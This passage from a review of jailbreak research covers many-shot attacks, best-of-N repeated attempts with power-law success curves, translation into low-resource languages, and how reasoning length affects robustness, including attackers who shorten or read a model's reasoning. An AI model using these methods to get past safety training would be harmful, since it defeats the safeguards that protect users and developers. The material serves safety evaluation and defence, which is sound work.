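| Longer examples, same number | Little change | Attack gets stronger |
| Harmless text instead of harmful examples | Attack mostly fails | Attack still works |

Kim and colleagues filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, using 128 long ones, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. They tested Llama and Qwen2.5 models with context windows of about that size. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the prompt's total length, and it rose sharply near 2^17 tokens (131,072), at the edge of the window. They then replaced the harmful examples with ordinary questions and answers, essays or meaningless filler. On the Llama models, these prompts often worked at least as well as the harmful examples.

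These findings contradict all three predictions in the middle column, but most of the tests also included a separate jailbreak instruction at the start. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The results with filler may therefore show how a long prompt changes the effect of that jailbreak, rather than how well a long prompt works by itself.

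Kim and colleagues also question using loss to measure whether an attack works. On Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell steadily as they added examples, while the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. Loss tends to fall in any long prompt because the model has more text to base its predictions on, so a smooth power law is not enough to show that an attack works. Anil and colleagues also reported rising rates of harmful replies from Claude 2.0, however, and the objection doesn't account for that main result.

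The best evidence that examples matter comes from short prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery's prompts were at most a sixteenth of the length at which Kim and colleagues saw the sharp rise, but the share of inappropriate replies to the first set of questions still rose from 5% with no examples to 44% with 48. When the examples were similar conversations in which the assistant had refused the harmful questions, the model never gave a truly inappropriate reply. The content of the examples clearly mattered at this length, although examples of refusals probably push a model towards refusing rather than acting as neutral filler.

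Harmful examples had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B in Kim and colleagues' study but a large effect in Ackerman and Panickssery's. The prompt format may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues' printed template uses plain labels for the user and the assistant. If the model received these labels as ordinary text, the test resembled Ackerman and Panickssery's cleaned input, where the success rate of harmful examples fell from 44% to 1%. Kim and colleagues also removed every request that any of three models had answered without an attack, so the 50 that remained were harder to get answered.

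Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that long, harmless context can also weaken refusals by itself. But in their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, unrelated text had much less effect than text on the same subject as the request, a difference that length alone can't easily explain.

Both explanations are probably right, but for different prompt lengths. In prompts of up to some tens of thousands of tokens, harmful examples seem to be the main cause of weaker refusals. Near the end of the context window, models handle all text less well, and their refusals may become unreliable whatever the prompt contains. Arora and colleagues noticed this decline and left out the last tenth of each window, so their curves don't cover the lengths where Kim and colleagues found the sharp rise. A better test would use the model's real conversation markers and no added jailbreak, and would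 vary the number of examples and their length separately.

### Newer models and million-token windows

Newer commercial models resist the attack better, at least with a few hundred examples. In tests by Chen and colleagues, attacks with 256 examples succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Shah and colleagues had found a success rate of 50% on the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both studies used HarmBench requests, but with different judges and prompts. The success rate on both newer models was still rising as the number of examples grew.

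A larger window could strengthen the attack by holding more examples, but it might also change the length at which the model starts to handle text badly. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, built on models with windows of one to two million tokens. Their performance dropped sharply by about 100,000 tokens. A model can therefore have trouble with long text well before its window is full, so the rise near 2^17 tokens may have been due more to the prompt's length than to its closeness to the window's limit.

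As the prompts grew, some models refused more often and others less often, and a higher refusal rate may partly reflect a failure to do the task at all. The added text was padding rather than hundreds of harmful examples, so these results show how length affects an agent but not how well a many-shot attack would work at the same length. At 250 tokens per example, a million-token window holds about 4,000 examples, roughly 16 times as many as Chen and colleagues tried on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

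## Repeated attempts and how success grows with their number

An attacker can also get past refusals by repeating a request, because a model's replies are partly random. A refusal may be by far the most likely reply, but each attempt could produce a different one, so an attacker can increase the chance of success by using more inference-time compute.

At temperature zero, sending the same request twice gives nearly the same reply, but an attacker can still get varied replies by changing the request slightly each time. Best-of-N attacks usually combine such changes with random sampling at a temperature above zero.

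### Best-of-N attacks

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 HarmBench requests and sent each model up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of each, stopping at the first harmful answer. They checked by hand every reply the judge flagged. A reply counted as harmful if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once without alterations. The attack success rate rose to 41% with 100 altered copies and 78% with 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% with 100 copies, for about $9, and 89% with 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% for a single plain request to 50%. A version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence trained into the model to interrupt harmful output, reached 52%.

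All these models are out of date, but the attack also worked on at least one later model, GPT-4.1 mini, released in 2025. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a success rate of 93% after 1,000 tries. That figure comes from an automatic judge, so it may be somewhat too high.

On three models, trying 500 altered copies of each request succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as trying 500 identical copies. Temperature mattered less than these alterations. Setting it to zero lowered the final success rate by 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) to 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Few of the successful copies were reliable jailbreaks. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again at the normal temperature, the copies produced a harmful answer only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

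Repeating the same request can also work on a weaker model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model, using the default temperature of a popular program for running models at home. None succeeded with one try per request, but with 100 tries each, an LLM judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests. An informal check by hand found about 42%.

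Repetition also strengthens other attacks. Hughes and colleagues put a many-shot prompt with 100 examples in front of each altered copy of a request. The prompt alone succeeded on 6.3% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding it to the altered copies cut the number needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

### How the success rate grows

A request counts as broken once any attempt at it produces a harmful answer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that the request is still unbroken after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. When p is 1%, every 100 further attempts reduce this probability to about 37% of its previous value.

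However, some requests in a test are much harder to break than others. Suppose that p is 1/100 for half of them and 1/10,000 for the other half. The last column shows what would happen if every request had the average p instead.

| Tries | Easier half broken | Harder half broken | All requests broken | If all had the average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
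| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The last two columns have the same success rate after one try, but after 1,000 tries one reaches 55% and the other 99%. The difference depends mostly on how many requests have a near-zero chance of success on each try.

Real requests don't fall into two neat groups. A common way to describe their spread is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 in which the density at p is proportional to

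p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1)

A small a puts many requests close to zero. To find the share of requests still unbroken after N tries, we average (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the integral has the same form as before:

share unbroken = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b) ≈ C · N^(−a)

B(a, b) is the constant that makes the density add up to one. C is Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. The approximation holds for large N. When a and b are both 1, every value of p is equally likely and the exact share is 1/(N + 1).

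The average failure rate across requests falls as a power law in the number of tries, even though each request's own failure rate falls exponentially. After N tries, most requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded at least once, while most with p well below 1/N have not. The share that has never succeeded is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N, which under the Beta distribution is proportional to N^(−a) for large N.

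If a is 0.5, a hundred times as many tries cuts the unbroken share to a tenth. If a is 0.25, it cuts the share only to about a third. A small a therefore means that success grows slowly. (Feng and colleagues, who derived this law for jailbreaks, remark at one point that a small value means rapid growth, but their own equation implies the opposite.)

Hughes and colleagues had already found a similar curve by experiment. They fitted −log(success rate) = c·N^(−d), which is nearly the same law when the success rate is high, because −log(x) is close to 1 − x when x is near 1. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this puzzling, because repeated attempts at any one request should give an exponential. They confirmed in the same data that each request followed an exponential. They also proved that the average over requests follows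 a power law with exponent d when the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(d−1), and, under mild conditions, only then.

This also explained the exception of Llama 3 8B, where success had grown faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request to that model within the allowed number of tries, so the test had no group of very hard requests to slow the growth.

Since the spread differs between attacks, their ranking can change with the number of tries. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that adds machine-written text to the request did better on the first try than one that uses altered copies of the request. By the 15th try, the altered copies had the higher success rate, and after 1,000 tries they had reached 93%, compared with 75% for the added text.

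### Several languages as several attempts

An attacker who translates a request into four languages has made four attempts. In their experiment on GPT-4, Yong and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so almost all the variation between attempts came from the language.

If success in one language were independent of success in the others, GPT-4's rates in Zulu (53.08%), Scots Gaelic (43.08%), Hmong (28.85%) and Guarani (15.96%) would combine to

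1 − (0.4692 × 0.5692 × 0.7115 × 0.8404) = 84%

The observed figure was 79%. The same calculation works for the other two groups of four languages.

| Languages | Best single language | Combined, if independent | Combined, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 53.1% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource | 13.3% | 29.5% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | 6.5% | 12.9% | 11.0% |

The observed rate is lower than the rate expected under independence in every group, so the same requests tended to fail in several languages. If failures were independent, 83 of the 520 requests would be expected to fail in all four low-resource languages, but 109 did. Hughes and colleagues also found that the requests that needed the most tries on one model usually needed many on the others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Translation difficulty may explain some of the overlap between languages, because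 nonsensical replies counted as failures and a request that is hard to translate into Hmong may also be hard to translate into Guarani.

Still, the shortfall in the low-resource group is only five points, so each new language was worth nearly as much as an independent attempt.

Different versions of a jailbreak overlap in much the same way. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack in which one model rewrites requests before they are sent to another. They gave the rewriting model three different sets of instructions, which succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of 100 requests to Mistral 7B. The combined rate, meaning the share of requests on which at least one version succeeded, was 88%, compared with the 93% expected if the versions succeeded independently. Maple and colleagues argue that papers should report this combined rate,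 since a defender who looks only at the best version would miss 19 of the requests that the attack can break.

The researchers also tried a different attack on Mistral 7B, using 36 settings. The best setting succeeded on 81% of the requests and the average setting on 16%, but for each of the 100 requests, at least one setting succeeded. Trying every setting takes 36 attempts per request, so the combined rate should be compared with the rate from 36 attempts at the best setting. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

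A lenient judge can make combined success rates nearly meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues tried the same four low-resource languages on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3 models with 7 or 8 billion weights. When they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the best-of-four rate was 96.0%. When an LLM judge checked whether the replies were specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English. The people who labelled GPT-4's replies in 2023 did not count such translations as successes, so this result doesn't undermine the 79% rate for GPT-4.

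### The dispute over the power law

By early 2026 the power law had an experiment, a theorem and a derivation behind it. Two later papers challenged it in different ways.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that success followed a power law when they sampled replies to plain requests. When they added adversarial text to the prompt, the unbroken share on some models fell much faster, roughly as

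C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

The exponential factor dominates when the number of attempts, N, is large. It appears if even the hardest request has some minimum chance of succeeding on each attempt, and that minimum sets μ. If some requests have chances arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. The researchers saw the exponential on Llama 3.2 3B but not on a stronger OpenAI model, and concluded that its appearance depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

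*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and this account of the exponential. It applies a "trap model" from the physics of glass. Each request has a barrier that the model must cross before it gives a harmful answer, and each alteration of the request adds another barrier of random height. Five numbers describe the distribution of these barriers for a given model. The logarithm of p is then roughly normally distributed across requests, so fewer requests have a p extremely close to zero than under a Beta distribution. The curve therefore keeps getting steeper as the number of tries grows, without approaching a fixed exponent.

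In Biroli's measurements on two Qwen2.5 language models, the local exponent (the steepness of the curve at a given number of tries) rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. The Beta model also produces a curve that starts shallow and steepens, so this is weaker evidence against it than it seems. With a = 3 and b = 50, its local exponent is about 0.1 at two tries and 2 at 100, before leveling off at 3. The Beta model and the competing model differ only in whether the exponent levels off.

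The forecasts are better evidence. Biroli fitted each law to attacks with up to 100 alterations per request and predicted the unbroken share for up to 10,000. The trap model's typical error was a factor of about 1.2, against 1.7 to 2 for the Beta model of Feng and colleagues. On the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 alterations. Beyond that, the unbroken share was below one in a thousand, or less than one request in a test of 400. The larger model is more useful for comparison because the forecasts separated while more requests were still unbroken.

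For this forecast, Biroli fitted the trap model to 300 replies for each of the 100 alterations, or 30,000 replies per request, which is more than the 10,000 attempts it then predicted. Most of the experiments added noise directly to the language model's internal representation of the request, which an attacker without the weights can't do. In a check of the main judge's labels on the smaller model, only 14% of the replies it had flagged were harmful. But the trap model also gave better forecasts with a stricter judge, and when two judges had to agree, so the main judge alone doesn't explain the trap model's advantage.

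Biroli attributes the exponential to the finite number of requests in the test. One of them is the hardest, and once the others have broken, the curve follows that request's exponential. The two-group example above behaves this way. After 10,000 tries, 18% of its requests are unbroken, and ten times as many tries would leave about two in 100,000. When Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests, the larger subsets switched to an exponential later, as this explanation predicts.

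That settles the point only for Biroli's data. Halder and colleagues added adversarial text that may raise the chance for every request, and in that case testing more requests would not remove the exponential. Running their attack on several times as many requests would show whether the switch to the exponential moves. Neither paper tested a language other than English or a recent leading model.

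*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four types of attack by the computation they use and fits another curve, a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. Attacks that use each attempt to improve the next don't make independent draws, so there is no particular reason to expect them to follow the laws above.

### Forecasting from few attempts

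The choice of law matters most when a developer wants to know what would happen after a million tries but can run only a hundred. Suppose a test sends each request 100 times and one request never succeeds. Its chance of success on each try could be zero. But a request with a 1/10,000 chance would also fail all 100 tries 99% of the time, and an attacker with 10,000 tries would probably succeed with it. Even a request with a 3% chance would fail all 100 tries about one time in twenty.

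The simplest forecast treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance of success, so it assumes that a request with no successes will never succeed. Feng and colleagues used this method to predict success after 1,000 tries from the results of 100, and its average error was 12.0 points. On GPT-4.1 mini with altered copies, it predicted 77% when the true figure was 93%. Their own method fits a Beta distribution to the number of successes per request, which allows for requests that could succeed but by chance had not yet done so. It predicted 89% in that case, and its average error was 1.7 points.

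Drawing a straight line through the early part of the curve on logarithmic axes can go wrong in the other direction. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain this with a curve made of two power laws, one large and steep, the other small and shallow. For example, let the unbroken share be

0.95/N + 0.05/N^0.1

The share is 13.5% at ten tries. A line through the first and tenth tries predicts 0.03% at 10,000 tries, but the true share is 2%, about 60 times as much. The shallow term, which was barely noticeable at the start, comes from a few very hard requests.

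Such lines can also predict success rates above 100%. Because the points on the curve all come from the same replies, rather than from separate measurements, a close fit is less reassuring than it appears. Kazdan and colleagues recommend fitting a Beta distribution, as Feng and colleagues later did, and making more of the attempts on the requests that have succeeded least often. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods across jailbreaks, mathematics and programming problems.

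They could check those forecasts only against 10,000 tries per request, too few to reliably distinguish chances below about one in 10,000. Some AI services have billions of interactions a day, so rarer failures can still matter. All these methods assume that each request's chance of success stays fixed. An attacker who reads the replies and adapts can succeed more often than forecast.

### What a safety test should report

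A single-attempt success rate doesn't show how success grows with more tries. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of requests that succeed at least once within each number of tries, and the same share for unaltered requests under the same settings. The difference between the two shows how much the attack adds beyond repetition alone. A test report might give both shares at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, and state how many requests never succeeded.

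*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the team that tested MultiJail on 16 models) shows how misleading the rate per attempt can be. On Gemma 2 9B, one defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, but 12 of 100 requests got past it within 100 tries. A separate guard model stopped only 95.6% of attempts, but 10 requests got past it. The first defence looks about 20 times better per attempt, yet it did slightly worse against a persistent attacker. The guard model's failures must have been concentrated in a few requests, because nearly all of the requests would have got past it if each had had the same 4.4% chance on every try.

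The attempts also have to differ. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt 100 times at temperature zero, which amounted to a single attempt. They now recommend counting the distinct replies to each request. A low count can reveal this mistake, but a filter that always returns the same refusal lowers the count too.

The judge's errors also accumulate as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a request that gets 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of being counted as broken. People should therefore check the replies that determine whether a request counts as broken, as Hughes and colleagues did, because a random sample would contain very few of them.

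A full curve is also more useful to a company that limits each user's attempts. If the limit is 100, the company can read the risk from a single account at 100 attempts on the curve, and the risk from an attacker with 50 accounts at 5,000.

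## Whether longer reasoning makes a model safer

A defender can also use extra inference-time compute, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. A model that answers immediately may miss the harmful purpose of a disguised request. With longer reasoning, it could restate the request plainly, identify the rule that applies and detect that the request breaks it.

The argument that longer reasoning makes a model safer assumes that the model knows the rule, that it uses the extra time to check the request, and that the attacker can neither see nor steer the reasoning. Each assumption holds only for some models and settings.

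### Teaching a model the rules

In older kinds of safety training, developers use written rules to label or grade examples, and the model infers the rules from the examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the rules. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then adds the relevant rules to a set of prompts and collects replies whose reasoning refers to them. Next, it removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on these prompts and replies, so the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from a second model that can read the rules.

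In OpenAI's example, a user asks for help hiding payments from the police and encodes the request in ROT13, a simple letter cipher. The o1 model decodes the request in its reasoning, finds the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. Wei and colleagues had found that GPT-4 often answered requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English. Reasoning could close such gaps, because the model can turn an unfamiliar input into one that its safety training covered. The same might work for a request in Zulu, if the model first translates it accurately into English.

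OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and was better at answering harmless requests. But o1 differed from those models in more than its reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

Reasoning ability alone doesn't give a model safety rules to follow. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, had little safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that it was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) also rated R1 as riskier than V3.

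Smaller models can learn to imitate safety reasoning and still give unsafe answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on reasoning written by stronger models. Many of the unsafe answers still contained reasoning in the new style. When the researchers drew eight replies to each harmful request, a large share of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try got a safe reply more than half the time. The training made unsafe answers less likely, but not rare enough to stop an attacker who can try repeatedly.

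A defender can also use this randomness. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies and kept the one whose internal representation was least like that of the original model. On average, this cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. They describe the downside as minimal, but test scores fell by about 8% in mathematics and 11% in general knowledge.

### Attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini

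In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied both the attacker's effort and the amount of reasoning the model did. They had o1-preview and o1-mini do more or less reasoning, without training them on the attacks or giving them advance information about what to expect.

Most of the tests used artificial rules with a clear right answer, so that disputes about what counts as harmful would not affect the results. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker succeeded if the model answered 42, added one to the correct answer, or multiplied it by seven.

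Many-shot attacks on these problems succeeded more often as the attacker added examples, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. A little more reasoning did help the attack at first when the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by seven, probably because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's pattern. With longer reasoning, the success rate also reached zero in most settings when the model read a web page containing planted instructions to output a particular word.

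More reasoning made the models more resistant to a set of 35 known jailbreaks combined with 60 harmful requests that broke OpenAI's rules. But an AI attacker that had up to 25 tries and rewrote its message after each failure usually succeeded within the first few, however long the model reasoned.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The AI attacker often removed the harmful purpose from the request, so the model gave general information that broke no rule. But the automatic grader compared the answer with the original request and could still count it as harmful. In a related test, a model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work but described in general terms how people had done so in the past, and the grader marked this as a failure. Part of the result therefore reflects a disagreement about what is harmful, which more reasoning can't settle when the rules leave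 the case open.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had found 20 successful prompts at each. The team then tried each level's successful prompts at the other four, which gave 80 prompts per level.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
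| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level roughly doubled the work needed to find a successful prompt. This is a real benefit, but much smaller than the one on arithmetic, where success rates were near zero. The middle three levels took about equal effort to attack, and the differences between the top three in the middle column are one or two prompts.

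Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response. The model must be able to separate instructions from other text, clear rules must exist, the model must know them, and it must be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their evidence concerns only the fourth condition.

### Whether models use the time to check the request

Several studies have found that reasoning makes open models less safe. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes. On one benchmark, the attack success rate fell as the limit shrank from 1,024 tokens, and was lowest with reasoning switched off. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reported a safety score for Qwen3-8B of 52.0% with reasoning and 75.6% without it. *Does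 Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) found that models became easier to disturb as they reasoned longer.

More reasoning seems to help when a request's harmful purpose is hard to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose purpose a model could recognise only by combining pieces of a long text. More reasoning made OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B safer, especially in longer contexts, though the gains diminished and some unsafe answers remained.

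The content of a model's reasoning may matter more for safety than its length. *RAPO* (2026) measured the share of the reasoning that was about safety. This share was higher when the model refused than when the attack succeeded, and it fell as the attacks became more complex. The correlation doesn't show that reasoning about safety causes refusals, since a model that is already going to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

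Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning changes a model's decision to refuse. They gave 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones to four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). A simple probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. The identity of that token predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the model's internal state before it had written any visible reasoning.

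The researchers then cut the reasoning off at different points and generated eight answers from each partial text. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers to a given prompt were nearly always consistent in either refusing or complying. In 15% to 34% of the samples, the text of the reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. Most of these switches had no measurable effect on the answer, and about three-quarters occurred when the outcome was already nearly certain.

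These results don't show that reasoning is useless, because cutting the text at 20% doesn't test what the first 20% contributed, and a correct early judgement on an obvious request needs no revision. Switching reasoning on and off gives better evidence. This changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of the prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both, while the other three models complied with more of both. A test that used only harmful requests would have made reasoning look helpful in one model and harmful in three.

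Adding safety reminders to the reasoning had a similar effect. On Olmo, a short reminder at the start cut compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%. Training the models on safety reasoning also mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that correcting the first few steps protected models better than suppressing or shortening their reasoning. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the outcome is largely determined early.

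Ri and colleagues tested models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the trade-off may be less severe for larger models. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to most single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Those results reflect the whole system, including all its safety training, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

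### When the attacker can see or steer the reasoning

OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden from users, but people who run open models can read all of those models' reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, using 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They set the length of the reasoning between 100 and 16,000 tokens by cutting it off or prompting the model to continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

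Longer reasoning usually helped when only the final answer was judged. The model QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret contained in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of plain harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

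Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help. Harmful requests also come without the rule that forbids them, which may matter as much. In the two tests where results improved, the prompt told the model what to protect or ignore.

The results reversed when anything harmful in the reasoning counted as a failure. R1-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, kept its reasoning free of planted instructions about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and less than 20% of the time with 16,000. For harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew.

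Suppose each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, given that nothing harmful has appeared so far. The probability that something harmful appears within L tokens is then at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with each token counted as an attempt. If p is one in 10,000, the probability is about 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000. An attacker who can read the reasoning needs only one such passage to succeed, even if the model's final answer is a refusal.

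Some of the reversal follows from this way of counting. Adding tokens cannot remove a harmful passage already in the text, so the measured failure rate can only stay level or rise as the text continues. The rate approaches 100% if p stays above some minimum, but a model that has firmly settled on refusing may have almost no chance of writing anything harmful afterwards, and its failure rate would level off. Pushing models to continue past the point where they would normally stop may also have produced harmful passages that would not appear in normal use.

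The practical risk depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model does little harm if it mentions a planted instruction in its reasoning and then ignores it. But a secret or a set of dangerous instructions is useful to an attacker even if it appears only in the reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning removes much of this risk, but not all of it. Some models can use tools while they reason, so they may take an unsafe action before the final answer. In a simulation, Phi-4-Reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls in 100% of cases when it reasoned for 100 tokens, but in about 87% when it reasoned for 8,000. This result is preliminary because the model only wrote the calls as text. Attackers can also trick a model into revealing hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants did so at least ten times each with o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. This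 success rate is low, but an attacker who can send many samples could still succeed.

An attacker can sometimes influence a model's reasoning without seeing it. Zaremba and colleagues found that they could get a model to reason less, which made another attack more successful. This worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A provider could watch for unusually short reasoning as a sign of this attack. Other attacks distract the model so that it reasons about something other than the rules.

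Unusually long reasoning can be a warning sign too. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. This doesn't prove the length caused the failures, since a confusing prompt could cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

Some of the disagreement between studies may also come from the type of attack they used. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) suggests that studies finding reasoning harmful often used attacks that target the reasoning, while those finding it helpful used general attacks. This can't explain all of it, because Ri and colleagues found more compliance in three models without any attack on the reasoning.

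### Reasoning and robustness from training

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that extra compute helps most when training has already given the model some resistance to the attack. A model can apply a safety rule to an altered input only if it understands the input well enough to follow instructions about it.

McDonald and colleagues tested this with images, because Zaremba and colleagues had found that more reasoning helped little against altered images. At the highest level of reasoning, these images still fooled a version of o1 39% of the time, compared with 46% at the start. McDonald and colleagues compared three related models with no, light or heavy training on altered images. A white-box attacker changed a picture of a football step by step until the model described its shape as a cube. The researchers added compute by repeating an instruction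 that conflicted with the attacker's goal. The table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed, over 12 variations of this test.

| Training on altered images | No instruction | Once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

Repeating the instruction made the heavily trained model much harder to attack and barely affected the untrained one. When the attacker could make only smaller changes to the image, the lightly trained model benefited more, and the number of steps rose from 18.8 to 27.2. This supports the hypothesis, but a longer prompt is not the same as longer reasoning.

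In a second test, the same three models reasoned step by step about 200 altered photographs, and their accuracy rose by 6.5, 9.5 and 11 percentage points respectively. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the two larger gains were statistically significant. But the gap between 6.5 and 9.5 points is only six photographs, so the difference in significance is weak evidence that the untrained model benefited less.

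Their test of a true reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, is more relevant. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made it significantly more robust only after the researchers had trained its image-processing component to resist such changes. If the hypothesis also holds for text, extra reasoning should help least in the languages that a model's training covered least, though McDonald and colleagues did not test this.

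### Reasoning about requests in low-resource languages

Reasoning can reduce harmful answers in several languages at once, as it did for Grok on the MultiJail requests in English and Bengali. But it doesn't always close the gap between languages. In *ACTR*, a separate team (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 12% of the MultiJail requests in English and 63% in Swahili.

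Reasoning models often reason in English even when the request is in another language. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the quality of that reasoning explained the safety gap between languages. They gave each model the reasoning it had written for the English version of a request, then asked it to answer the version in the other language. Across six languages, the average rate of unsafe answers hardly changed, going from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Google's Gemma 4 12B.

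They also counted cases in which the reasoning was safe but the answer was not. The table gives both figures as shares of all requests.

| Language | Qwen3-8B: unsafe answers | Qwen3-8B: unsafe after safe reasoning | Gemma 4: unsafe answers | Gemma 4: unsafe after safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.7% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Chinese | 9.2% | 2.5% | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 14.9% | 3.8% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
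| Thai | 13.3% | 2.9% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
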